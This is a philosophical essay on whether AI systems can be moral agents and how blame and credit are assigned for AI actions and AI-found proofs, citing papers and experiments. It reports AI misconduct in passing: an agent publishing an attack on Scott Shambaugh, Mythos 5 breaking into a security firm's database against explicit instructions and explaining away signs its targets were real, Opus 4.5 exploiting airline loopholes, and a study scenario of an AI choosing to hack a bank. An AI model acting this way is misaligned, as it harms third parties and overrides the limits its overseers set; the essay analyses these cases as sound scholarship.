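Most accounts of moral agency start with the ability to act on goals, which List would grant to some AI systems and Keshet would not. Toddlers and many animals can act on goals, so philosophers usually require something more, but they disagree about whether this includes understanding moral reasons, owning one's acts, or being able to suffer or feel guilt.

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a moral agent doesn't need free will or mental states. It must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and be able to change the rules that govern those changes. An observer sets a threshold for its conduct, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

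Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an evil act if it was the source of the act, but it is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. This distinction would suit an investigator who has to find which of fifty programs deleted a hospital's records and shut that program down. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can hold it responsible. The disagreement is partly about words, because being accountable in this sense doesn't mean deserving blame. The threshold for counting an agent as evil is also very strict, since a single lapse would make almost any human evil.

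*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts a user's view of a program with its designer's. It argues that if the designer can see that a table controls the program and that the program can't modify the table, the program is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility. This test is hard to apply to language-model agents. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could rewrite its own instruction file but not the model's weights. To the model's developer, that file is just more input to an unchanged network, but to the operator it is part of the agent.

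### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Philosophers use "zombie" to mean an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. Véliz argues that a zombie couldn't be a moral agent. It might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never have felt pain, so it couldn't understand what it means to hurt someone. Nothing would matter to it, and its values would only be items on a list, perhaps with weights attached. Véliz thinks algorithms are like zombies in this respect. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction and doesn't understand the person's aching arms as a reason to help.

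Part of this argument is out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a program told not to make people cry would need a special exception for vaccinating children. Today's language models can work out that exception without being told, and Opus 4.5 stopped using the airline's loopholes once the policy included an explanation of its purpose. But the central claim is that acting for moral reasons requires feeling, and better behaviour can't refute it, because a zombie would behave exactly like a person while feeling nothing.

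Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies by taking the abilities of a moral agent one at a time and asking whether each needs consciousness:

- **Acting intentionally.** This takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything.
- **Having moral concepts.** A being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, that causing it is bad and how it affects what they do.
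- **Responding to moral reasons.** Someone who sees that the quick way home would injure a bystander can count that against taking it, with or without a pang.
- **Understanding morality.** This largely means following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one, and applying it to new cases. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

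Véliz can answer that people have at least felt some pain, which gives them a starting point for understanding the octopus. Semler concedes that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. The example of psychopaths doesn't settle the matter either. Véliz sees them as intelligent people who can't appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other defects in their reasoning explain the problem.

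Semler's argument is more convincing about understanding than about caring. A being that knew everything about pain except how it feels would know enough to avoid causing it, but it is harder to say why it would want to. Semler relies on the common view that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it feels like anything. If so, a machine with a firm tendency to protect people has the desire that morality requires. Véliz would say that the machine doesn't care about them at all, and no test of its behaviour could show who is right.

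The capacity to feel may matter more to how a wrongdoer can answer for an act than to whether it did wrong. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) surveys theories of what blame is for, including Miranda Fricker's view that blame aims to produce remorse, a painful awareness of the wrong one has done. A machine that felt nothing might understand a criticism and correct its conduct, but it couldn't feel remorse.

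### Can a system that maximises a reward obey a norm?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) sets consciousness aside and gives a mathematical argument that language models can't be agents. An agent that is subject to norms must treat some acts as forbidden, not merely undesirable, and must stop when it is about to commit one, even if continuing looks best overall. Developers train language models on a reward that combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user earns 101, the model will give up accuracy. Sarma concludes that further training can't fix this.

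The use of a single number doesn't prove that much. Let $v$ be 1 if an act crosses a boundary and 0 if it doesn't. Let $s$ be the value of everything else about the act, from 0 up to a maximum of $S$, and score the act as

$$R = s - Mv.$$

If the penalty $M$ is larger than $S$, every forbidden act scores below zero and every permitted act scores zero or more. A system that maximises $R$ will never knowingly cross the boundary as long as it has a permitted option, and stopping can be one. Sarma could reply that the system avoids forbidden acts because they score badly, not because they are wrong. That may be true, but it is a different objection from saying that a large enough reward can outweigh any boundary.

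Sarma's argument is stronger under uncertainty. Suppose $S$ is 100 and $M$ is 200. An act with a 4% chance of crossing the boundary has an expected penalty of 8 points, so the system will take that risk to gain 10. Mythos 5 faced this kind of uncertainty about whether its targets were real. But people also accept small risks of doing something terrible, for instance whenever they drive, so being willing to take such risks can't by itself disqualify a moral agent.

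Sarma also assumes that a system trained to maximise a reward goes on maximising it in use. A released language model computes probabilities for the next token and normally doesn't calculate a reward. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet it produced people who keep promises even when this requires great sacrifice. Sarma distinguishes people, who use optimisation for some purposes, from systems that optimisation determines completely. Critics would dispute that trained networks belong in the second group.

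The hacking incidents support a weaker claim, that current models don't respect boundaries reliably. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to.

### Values that somebody else installed

Even a machine that understood morality and cared about people might only be acting on values that its developers had given it. The philosopher Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, raises a similar worry about human beings. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie has an ordinary life, reasons well and acts on values that he endorses. The argument runs:

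1. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie is not responsible for what he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, the origin of an ordinary person doesn't differ from Ernie's in any way that affects responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Mele doesn't commit himself to the conclusion. Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism can reject the first premise and hold Ernie responsible despite his strange origin. In that case, installed values don't excuse a machine either. Those who accept both premises have to excuse the machine, but they also have to excuse everyone else if the universe is deterministic. Anyone who wants to excuse only machines has to find another difference between them and people, such as an inability to revise their values.

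Diana knew what Ernie would do, whereas Anthropic didn't expect Mythos 5 to enter a security firm's database. Suppose Diana had sneezed and put the egg together at random. Ernie would no longer be carrying out anybody's plan, which weakens the objection if the plan was what made him seem unfree. But he would have had no more say over his own character than before, so if that was the problem, Diana's ignorance makes no difference.

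Developers are between the careful goddess and the careless one, because they choose a model's general values but produce some of its tendencies by accident. Nobody at Anthropic wanted a reckless model, so it would be odd to say that Anthropic carried out the break-ins through Mythos 5, but it doesn't follow that the model was responsible for them.

Dennett's discussion of brainwashing suggests a better test of responsibility than predictability. Training makes students more responsible if new evidence and good arguments can still change their minds afterwards, and less responsible if neither can. Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real. By this test, the more firmly training had fixed that habit, the less responsible the model was, even though it was also more dangerous. Courts and families face much the same difficulty with people who grew up in cults.

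### What could blaming a machine achieve?

Even if no current machine deserves blame, blaming one might still serve a purpose. John Danaher argued in 2016 that machines could create a "retribution gap". After a terrible harm, people want somebody punished and look to the law to do it. If a machine did the harm and none of the people behind it deserves punishment, the law may be unable to satisfy them, and they may lose trust in it.

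Gogoshin describes two replies to Danaher's worry. Kraaijeveld argued in 2020 that we shouldn't trust our retributive intuitions. That may be good advice, but Danaher's worry is about what the public wants, whether or not it should. Peter Königs suggests that penalties meant to prevent future harm could also satisfy people's desire for justice. A large fine might do so, but experiments on how people assign blame are a better way to find out than philosophical argument.

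In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) are willing to give up retribution as a reason to blame machines. They doubt that blame could hurt a machine and see nothing good in hurting the guilty for its own sake. But blame can also change a wrongdoer's behaviour, start a conversation about what went wrong, register a protest, express the speaker's values and adjust a relationship. Suppose a self-driving car puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn it are standing up for themselves and telling others how they expect drivers to behave, even if their blame doesn't affect the car. Similarly, people still condemn slaveholders who died long ago.

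Blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is usually wrong because it hurts them. Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection mostly disappears if blame doesn't hurt a machine, and that it may then make sense to blame a machine that isn't blameworthy. They claim only that we have some reason to do this, which other reasons may outweigh.

The slaveholders are an imperfect comparison, because they deserved blame when they were alive. Pedestrians could also protest just as effectively by saying that the car is dangerous and that its maker should have put safety first. Blame is also a limited way to change a language model's behaviour. Criticism can influence a model while it remains in the conversation or the agent's notes, but other copies will carry on as before unless the developer uses the criticism in training. The agent that attacked Shambaugh later published an apology, but didn't tell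 him who was running it.

### Making the agent a legal person

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give AI systems, setting aside what those systems deserve. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can grant separately, so courts could penalise an agent that has no vote and may not be conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

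Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then does damage, the victim has nobody to sue. Under maritime law, when a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money, cancel its registration or halt its software.

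Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it. An agent's software may cost almost nothing to copy, and someone could restart it under another name. Leibo and colleagues recognise this problem and discuss permanent identities, deposits that an agent would forfeit for misconduct, and records of which agent created which. The companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered agents. These measures would probably help victims more than calling the agent a "person", which mainly gives a court a defendant to name.

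Leibo and colleagues also propose that agents hold capital or insurance to cover the damage they do. Their model is the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner let a slave use for business. The fund also capped the owner's liability. If an agent with $50,000 caused $2 million of damage under such a cap, its victims would lose the chance to recover the other $1.95 million from its owner. Owners would have a reason to give risky work to agents with little money.

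Legal personhood could therefore help victims who can't find an owner but harm those who can. Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, focus mostly on missing owners, but they add that owners who can be found may avoid paying by arguing that they didn't foresee what the agent would do. Strict liability would solve that second problem more directly than personhood would.

Véliz fears that blaming algorithms will let the people behind them avoid blame and so encourage carelessness. Altehenger and Menges accept that this can happen, but point out that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and that sometimes the real culprit isn't there when a victim needs support. They imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects on the spot shows solidarity with the other customers without excusing the manufacturer.

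Blaming a machine also needn't reduce the blame on people. When Anthropic called its models reckless, it also admitted to a mistake in how it had trained Mythos 5. People are more likely to escape blame when the inquiry ends with the machine. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh may truthfully say that the agent decided to publish the post, but still has to explain why nobody read it first.

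## How much credit do people deserve for what a machine finds?

Much of the case against the operator whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh is that they did very little, when a few minutes' reading would have prevented the harm. If the agent had instead made Matplotlib twice as fast while the operator did equally little, hardly anyone would think the operator deserved much praise.

In 2023, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues generalized this contrast in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*. They argued that people deserve credit for a good outcome only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or made some sacrifice, but can deserve blame for a bad outcome just by being reckless or negligent. A language model lets its user produce good text with little effort or skill, but it doesn't stop the user from being careless with it. Users can therefore be fully to blame for bad output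 while deserving only part of the credit for good output.

In the Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), John Danaher quotes the thesis of a paper he co-wrote, that generative AI "elevates the bar for earning credit" while the standards for blame stay the same. The argument supports only one reading of this, that the standard for credit hasn't changed and people who use AI do less to meet it. It doesn't support the other reading, that the standard itself rises, so that work a machine can do earns less credit even when a person does it by hand.

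The mathematician Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, accepts something like the second. When judging a paper, Guo would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened to perform that component manually". That seems an unfair way to judge what the person did. Someone who climbs a mountain on foot deserves no less admiration after a cable car opens. Guo's rule makes more sense for a hiring committee, which may want to know what a candidate can add to the software.

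### Are the premises true?

Effort can't be the only thing that earns credit. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) point out that an opera might be no less of an achievement for Mozart because he wrote it more easily than a lesser composer would have. The premise allows for this, because talent can take the place of effort. It also fits cases without AI. Someone who throws a lifebelt to a drowning swimmer deserves thanks but only modest praise, and would deserve severe blame for walking past. This asymmetry between praise and blame is old, but AI makes it more important by letting people produce valuable things as easily as throwing a lifebelt.

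The premise about blame is true but incomplete, because what counts as careless depends on what the user could have checked. A lawyer who cites cases that a chatbot invented could have looked them up in minutes. A user who relies on a model with a better record than any human expert, and misses a mistake that the experts would also have missed, may not have been careless. Effort can affect blame too. Someone who spends months forging documents seems worse than someone who does it on a whim in thirty seconds, because the work shows determination. So AI may sometimes reduce blame as well as credit, although it probably reduces credit more often.

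The usual reply to the third premise is that using a model well takes skill. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, imagines a person who sends an AI system hundreds or thousands of prompts before it produces a new theorem. That person chose the problem, designed the prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument. Porsdam Mann and colleagues can accept this, because they base credit on how much skill and effort the person contributed. Their argument mainly concerns people who type one prompt and take the first answer.

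Choosing a problem can take great skill or almost none. A mathematician who asks a good new question has contributed something important, but anyone can copy a famous problem from a list. Machines may also learn to choose problems. In *A new type of paper mill*, Dolores-Cuenca (2026) imagines a group that trains one program to recognise important mathematical questions and passes its questions to other programs to solve. If the other programs solved 2% of 10,000 questions, the group would have 200 papers on problems it did not choose.

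One person would need more than eight years to post those papers on arXiv, the server where many researchers publish before peer review, because it has limited each person to two submissions a month since October 2026. Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, reports that monthly submissions had roughly quadrupled in a decade, to about 40,400.

Checking a result also takes skill, which is sometimes rare. But the person who checks it earns credit only for checking, just as an editor who recognises a great novel deserves credit for good judgment but not for writing it.

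### What makes something an achievement?

Danaher and Nyholm consider four things when they judge how great an achievement is:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- what it cost them in effort, time or stress
- how freely they did it

None of these alone determines how much credit someone deserves. A lottery winner caused their own wealth by buying a ticket, but the ticket won only by luck. An amateur may struggle more during a marathon than a professional does, but years of training made the race easier for the professional. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

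An achievement gap occurs when work produces good results that the people involved can't claim as achievements. Danaher and Nyholm think automation tends to cause such gaps because it reduces the effort and sacrifice required of people and weakens the causal link between their work and the result. The gap depends largely on which part of the work people keep. Engineers who design a car for robots to build keep the creative part, while people who assemble a car designed by an algorithm only follow instructions. People who maintain the machines are more like a touring musician's road crew, who do necessary work but don't perform.

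Even designers can lose part of their claim to credit. Danaher and Nyholm argue that AlphaGo's designers were not, in any meaningful sense, responsible for its particular winning moves, and Dennett said much the same of Deep Blue's designers. The distinction between an instance and a type applies here too, since AlphaGo's designers can't take credit for move 37 but can take credit for building a program that beats champions, which is arguably a greater achievement than any single move.

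Danaher and Nyholm begin with Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019 because he felt that even the best human Go player was no longer at the top. But Lee's victories were as much his own as before. He had lost his rank, which is a real loss but different from an achievement gap.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous and that its weak version means only that achievement gaps may appear. That version is easy to accept, since automation clearly takes some achievements away from some workers. But this doesn't mean people will achieve less overall, because new kinds of work may bring new achievements.

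### Who found it, who checked it and who signed it?

Several mathematical discoveries from the autumn of 2026 show how differently people can assign credit for similar contributions.

One concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. A subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had asked whether the same holds for bounded operators on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where subspaces must also contain their limit points. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper with a counterexample. The listed author is "Claude, Anthropic".

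According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and helped improve the wording. The model had read a construction from a related OpenAI result nine days before finding the proof. Antipov explains in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the model borrowed the general idea of building an operator out of blocks but devised a different way for the blocks to interact. The paper acknowledges that the proof drew on the OpenAI construction.

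Anthropic also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. A computer can't tell whether the formal theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind, so somebody has to check that. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) checked this and ran the proof through three separate checkers. It confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces and not just the more general Banach spaces, for which Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in the 1980s.

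On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network and uses no randomness, a combination researchers had sought for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

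In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that two standard assumptions in computer science are false. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed grows essentially as the square of the list's length, $n^2$, but it can grow as $n^{1.9992}$. That saves only about 1% for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, so the result matters because it refutes the assumption. The other assumption concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

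| | Invariant subspaces | Minimum spanning tree | 3SUM and shortest routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the problem come from? | A famous question from the 1930s | A question open for decades | Two standard assumptions in the field |
| Who found the main idea? | A Claude model, building on an OpenAI result | GPT-6.2 Astra | An Anthropic model |
| Who checked or improved it? | Anthropic's researchers and proof-checking software | The three human authors | The two human authors, who also strengthened the result |
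| Who signed the paper? | Claude | The three human authors | The two human authors |

The bylines are a poor guide to who found what. In all three cases a model found the main idea and people worked on the proof afterwards, but only one paper has a model as its author. Alman and Vassilevska Williams probably have the strongest claim to mathematical credit among the people involved, because they improved the result as well as its presentation. Khanna, Putterman and Song gave readers enough information to assign credit accurately.

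News coverage can be just as inconsistent. ABC News' headline *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a mathematician at Anthropic, with AI's help. The mathematician may well have contributed more to that proof than anyone did to the invariant subspace proof, but a headline can't establish that.

Like AlphaGo's designers, the developers of these models can take credit for building systems that prove hard theorems, but not for the idea behind a particular proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same 1979 conjecture a few hours apart. A near tie doesn't cancel anyone's claim to credit, but when rival models settle a famous question almost simultaneously, their general ability probably explains more of the result than the insight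 of whoever chose the question.

### When the credit belongs to somebody else

The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company then corrected its announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish researchers, and quotes the Spanish side as saying, "The method is ours." Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) names the researchers as Diego Córdoba, who had worked on the problem for years, and Córdoba's former student Luis Martínez Zoroa.

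The only thing missing here was an acknowledgement. A person who uses a colleague's method usually knows whose it is, but someone who publishes a model's proof may not know whose ideas it uses. Checking the proof should therefore include finding out where its ideas came from.

A dispute in biology is harder to resolve. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier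 that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The agents spent about 20,000 hours on the search, equivalent to more than two years for a single agent running without a break, but we can't tell from that figure who decided where they should look. If Anthropic's biologists pointed them towards the right kind of enzyme, "Claude-led" is misleading and the biologists deserve more of the credit than if the agents chose the direction themselves.

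A third possibility is that the model had learned of the Copenhagen finding. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied this, saying that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. Full logs of the search, including the instructions people gave, would help to settle how far the agents led it. If the two findings are the same, the Copenhagen team found the system first on any of these accounts. The discovery's value is also unclear, because in early October nobody yet knew what the system does.

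### Can an AI be an author?

Scientific authorship depends on more than who had the idea. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that an author contribute to the research, help write the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for all of it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a language model can arguably meet the first two criteria. It might produce words of approval, but it can't be accountable, and they report that *Nature* and *Science* banned AI authors for that reason. They recommend that authors acknowledge a model's contribution and publish the prompts and output. They did this themselves after using ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document.

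arXiv also told researchers in 2023 not to list AI tools as authors. Its code of conduct now makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", in the words that TechSpot quotes from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. If a paper contains clear evidence that its authors didn't check a model's output, they face a one-year ban, and after that their new papers must pass peer review first, The Decoder reports. CERN Courier gives examples of such evidence, including citations of papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

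These rules apply the blame half of the asymmetry by holding an author who wrote almost nothing responsible for the whole paper. They don't specify how much credit that author deserves. Some researchers worry that people could abuse the penalty by adding a colleague's name to a bad paper without permission.

The invariant subspace problem shows why accountability matters. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a positive solution to the problem. A gap in the proof came to light a few days later. They couldn't close it, so they withdrew the paper and promised not to announce another proof until other specialists had reviewed it. If Claude's paper had contained a similar gap, people at Anthropic would have had to deal with it.

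But readers may assume that the person named as answering for a paper also found the result. Hexagon, a new mathematics repository that also hosts Claude's paper, separates some of these roles. It names whoever contributed each work, and its labels show whether a human wrote most of the text and how much of it a human understands. That gives readers more useful information than a list of authors does.

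### Can credit be missing altogether?

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence writes in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians expect an author to understand a proof, verify it personally and take full responsibility for it. The group notes that people can now prompt a model to produce arguments that they can't understand or verify. By this standard, a correct proof may have no eligible author, because the model can't take responsibility for it and the person who prompted the model doesn't understand it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe a similar result in copyright, where a work with too little human input has no author.

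People can deserve some credit for a result even if it has no author. If Dolores-Cuenca's imaginary group produced an important proof, its members would deserve some for building the system, and earlier mathematicians would deserve some for the theorems it used. But possibly nobody would deserve credit for the central idea, unless the model did. One could reply, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do about blame, that there is no gap if nobody earned the credit. We don't see a gap, for example, when nobody deserves credit for a sunny day.

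That reply is more convincing for credit than for blame, because when nobody can claim a proof, there is no victim demanding an answer. The losses are less direct. A doctoral student who has spent two years on a problem may lose the chance to solve it, and universities will learn less about job candidates from their published results.

Some mathematicians object to more than the loss of credit. When OpenAI released over 700 files of mathematics on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called it "a demonstration of power" and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics. People can still earn credit for that understanding after a machine has found the proof. For example, the mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's counterexample.

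## How do people in fact assign blame and credit?

Several of the philosophers who argued that AI lowers a user's credit but not their blame have also tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in four countries about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a personalised model further trained on Robin's own past writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

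Americans gave Robin about 25 points less credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand, and the difference was about 19 points in Britain and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled the handwritten versions in Singapore. Measured by Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, the effects were 0.96 in the United States, 0.74 in Britain and 0.59 in China. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

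Robin regained much of the lost credit by using the personalised model. Participants gave Robin 14 points more credit with it than with the standard model in Britain (*d* = 0.58), and 18 points more in the United States and Singapore (*d* = 0.68 in both). In China the gain was only 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Some participants said the post was still Robin's work because the model had learned from Robin's writing. They seem to have traced credit back to earlier effort, much as we trace a drunk driver's blame back to an earlier decision.

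For harmful posts, the type of model made no significant difference to blame in Britain, the United States or Singapore. As one American put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Chinese participants blamed Robin 5 points more for using the personalised model (*d* = 0.34), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for people's experience of AI and attitudes to it. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing by hand (*d* = 0.67 and 0.78), which nobody had predicted. If that result holds up, using AI sometimes changes the standard for blame, perhaps because some people see relying on a model as a fault in itself.

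Robin received more blame than credit in every condition, even without AI. AI widened the gap in this experiment, mostly by lowering credit. Earp and colleagues caution that participants rated credit and blame on separate scales, so a point of one may not equal a point of the other. Robin also did very little checking in every version, so the results may not apply to someone who spends weeks guiding a model towards a proof.

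### Praise for a warning system

Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, not about how much credit or blame the model deserved. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about both a driver and the driver's AI assistant. In the study's scenario, the driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The assistant, which is either on or off, can warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver crashes in some versions and not in others. Participants rated their agreement with statements about responsibility on a slider from −100 to 100.

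Participants held the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was on than when it was off (*d* = 0.54), and the assistant 47 points more responsible (*d* = 0.95). When the driver avoided a crash, having the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 43 points (*d* = 0.95) and raised the assistant's by 137 (*d* = 3.49), so the two were rated about equally responsible. The active assistant got more credit than blame, with a rating 86 points higher for a safe outcome than for a crash (*d* = 1.64), while the driver's rating hardly changed. Robin got more blame than credit.

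Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a humanlike voice can't explain the result. Participants also said that the assistant was more like a tool than an agent. Longin and colleagues see a conflict between this belief and how participants assigned responsibility. The pattern was similar when participants rated praise and blame. Those ratings are harder to interpret as statements about causes than ratings of responsibility are, since people also say a seat belt was responsible for saving someone's life, meaning only that it made the difference.

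To find out whether any device would have this effect, Longin and colleagues gave another 194 people the crash story with a warning system that didn't use AI. People did not hold the system more responsible when it was switched on, but the driver's responsibility rating still fell by about 17 points (0.39). Longin and colleagues treat this fall as non-significant in their main analysis, but the confidence interval they report for it excludes zero. Part of the driver's reduced responsibility may therefore come from having a warning system of any kind. They didn't test a non-AI system that helped to prevent a crash, so it is unclear whether people would have praised one as much as the AI system.

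It may be sensible to praise a warning more than we blame it, because a warning that the driver follows helps prevent a crash, whereas a warning that the driver fails to act on usually doesn't cause the crash. Longin and colleagues add that people also hold human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones.

### Who robbed the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gave British and American participants stories in which an AI system could make the decision itself, unlike a warning system, which leaves the decision to the driver. In the basic story, a user called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far Brown and the AI each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have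 foreseen the outcome.

Fifty people read this story. They rated the AI higher than Brown on causation (80 against 42, *d* = 0.78), blame (78 against 45, *d* = 0.66) and foreseeability (68 against 38, *d* = 0.69). In a second experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI chose for itself. In a third, with another 160, they swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table gives the average ratings, the person's first and the AI's second.

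| | Cause | Blame | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |
| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 84 / 56 | 87 / 57 | 76 / 65 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 93 / 27 | 94 / 26 | 81 / 32 |

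People blamed Brown more when he ordered the hack (*d* = 0.96) and the AI more when it chose to hack (*d* = 0.48). It made almost no difference whether the AI also chose the goal. In that version, Brown gave no instruction and only told the AI that he wanted money for his political projects, yet he still got 49 points of blame. Some participants may have suspected his motives, or used the middle of the scale to show they were unsure.

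Participants thought that Brown could foresee the losses better when he had ordered the hack, which makes sense. Oddly, they also thought that the AI could foresee them better when it chose the hack (69) than when it was ordered to do it (52). An agent explicitly ordered to break into a bank should be at least as able to foresee that the bank will lose money. People may be adjusting their view of what an agent could foresee to match how much they blame it. If jurors do this too, a finding that harm was foreseeable may partly reflect blame they had already assigned.

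Swapping the roles showed that people blamed humans more than machines for the same conduct. A person who chose to hack got 94 points of blame, and an AI that did so got 74. The difference was larger for following orders, with 87 points for the person and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. That would be a reasonable ground for blaming it less, although today's models do refuse some requests.

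Other experiments suggest that people don't always go easier on machines. Carro and Lagnado cite experiments in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and healthcare experiments in which people blamed machines and humans about equally. In a 2015 experiment on moral dilemmas, people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person for the good of many. The scenario seems to matter at least as much as whether the agent is a machine.

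#### Adding a developer

In a fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both. When Brown ordered the hack, they blamed him most but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. When the AI chose to hack, they rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes but blamed the AI more. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of Brown but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

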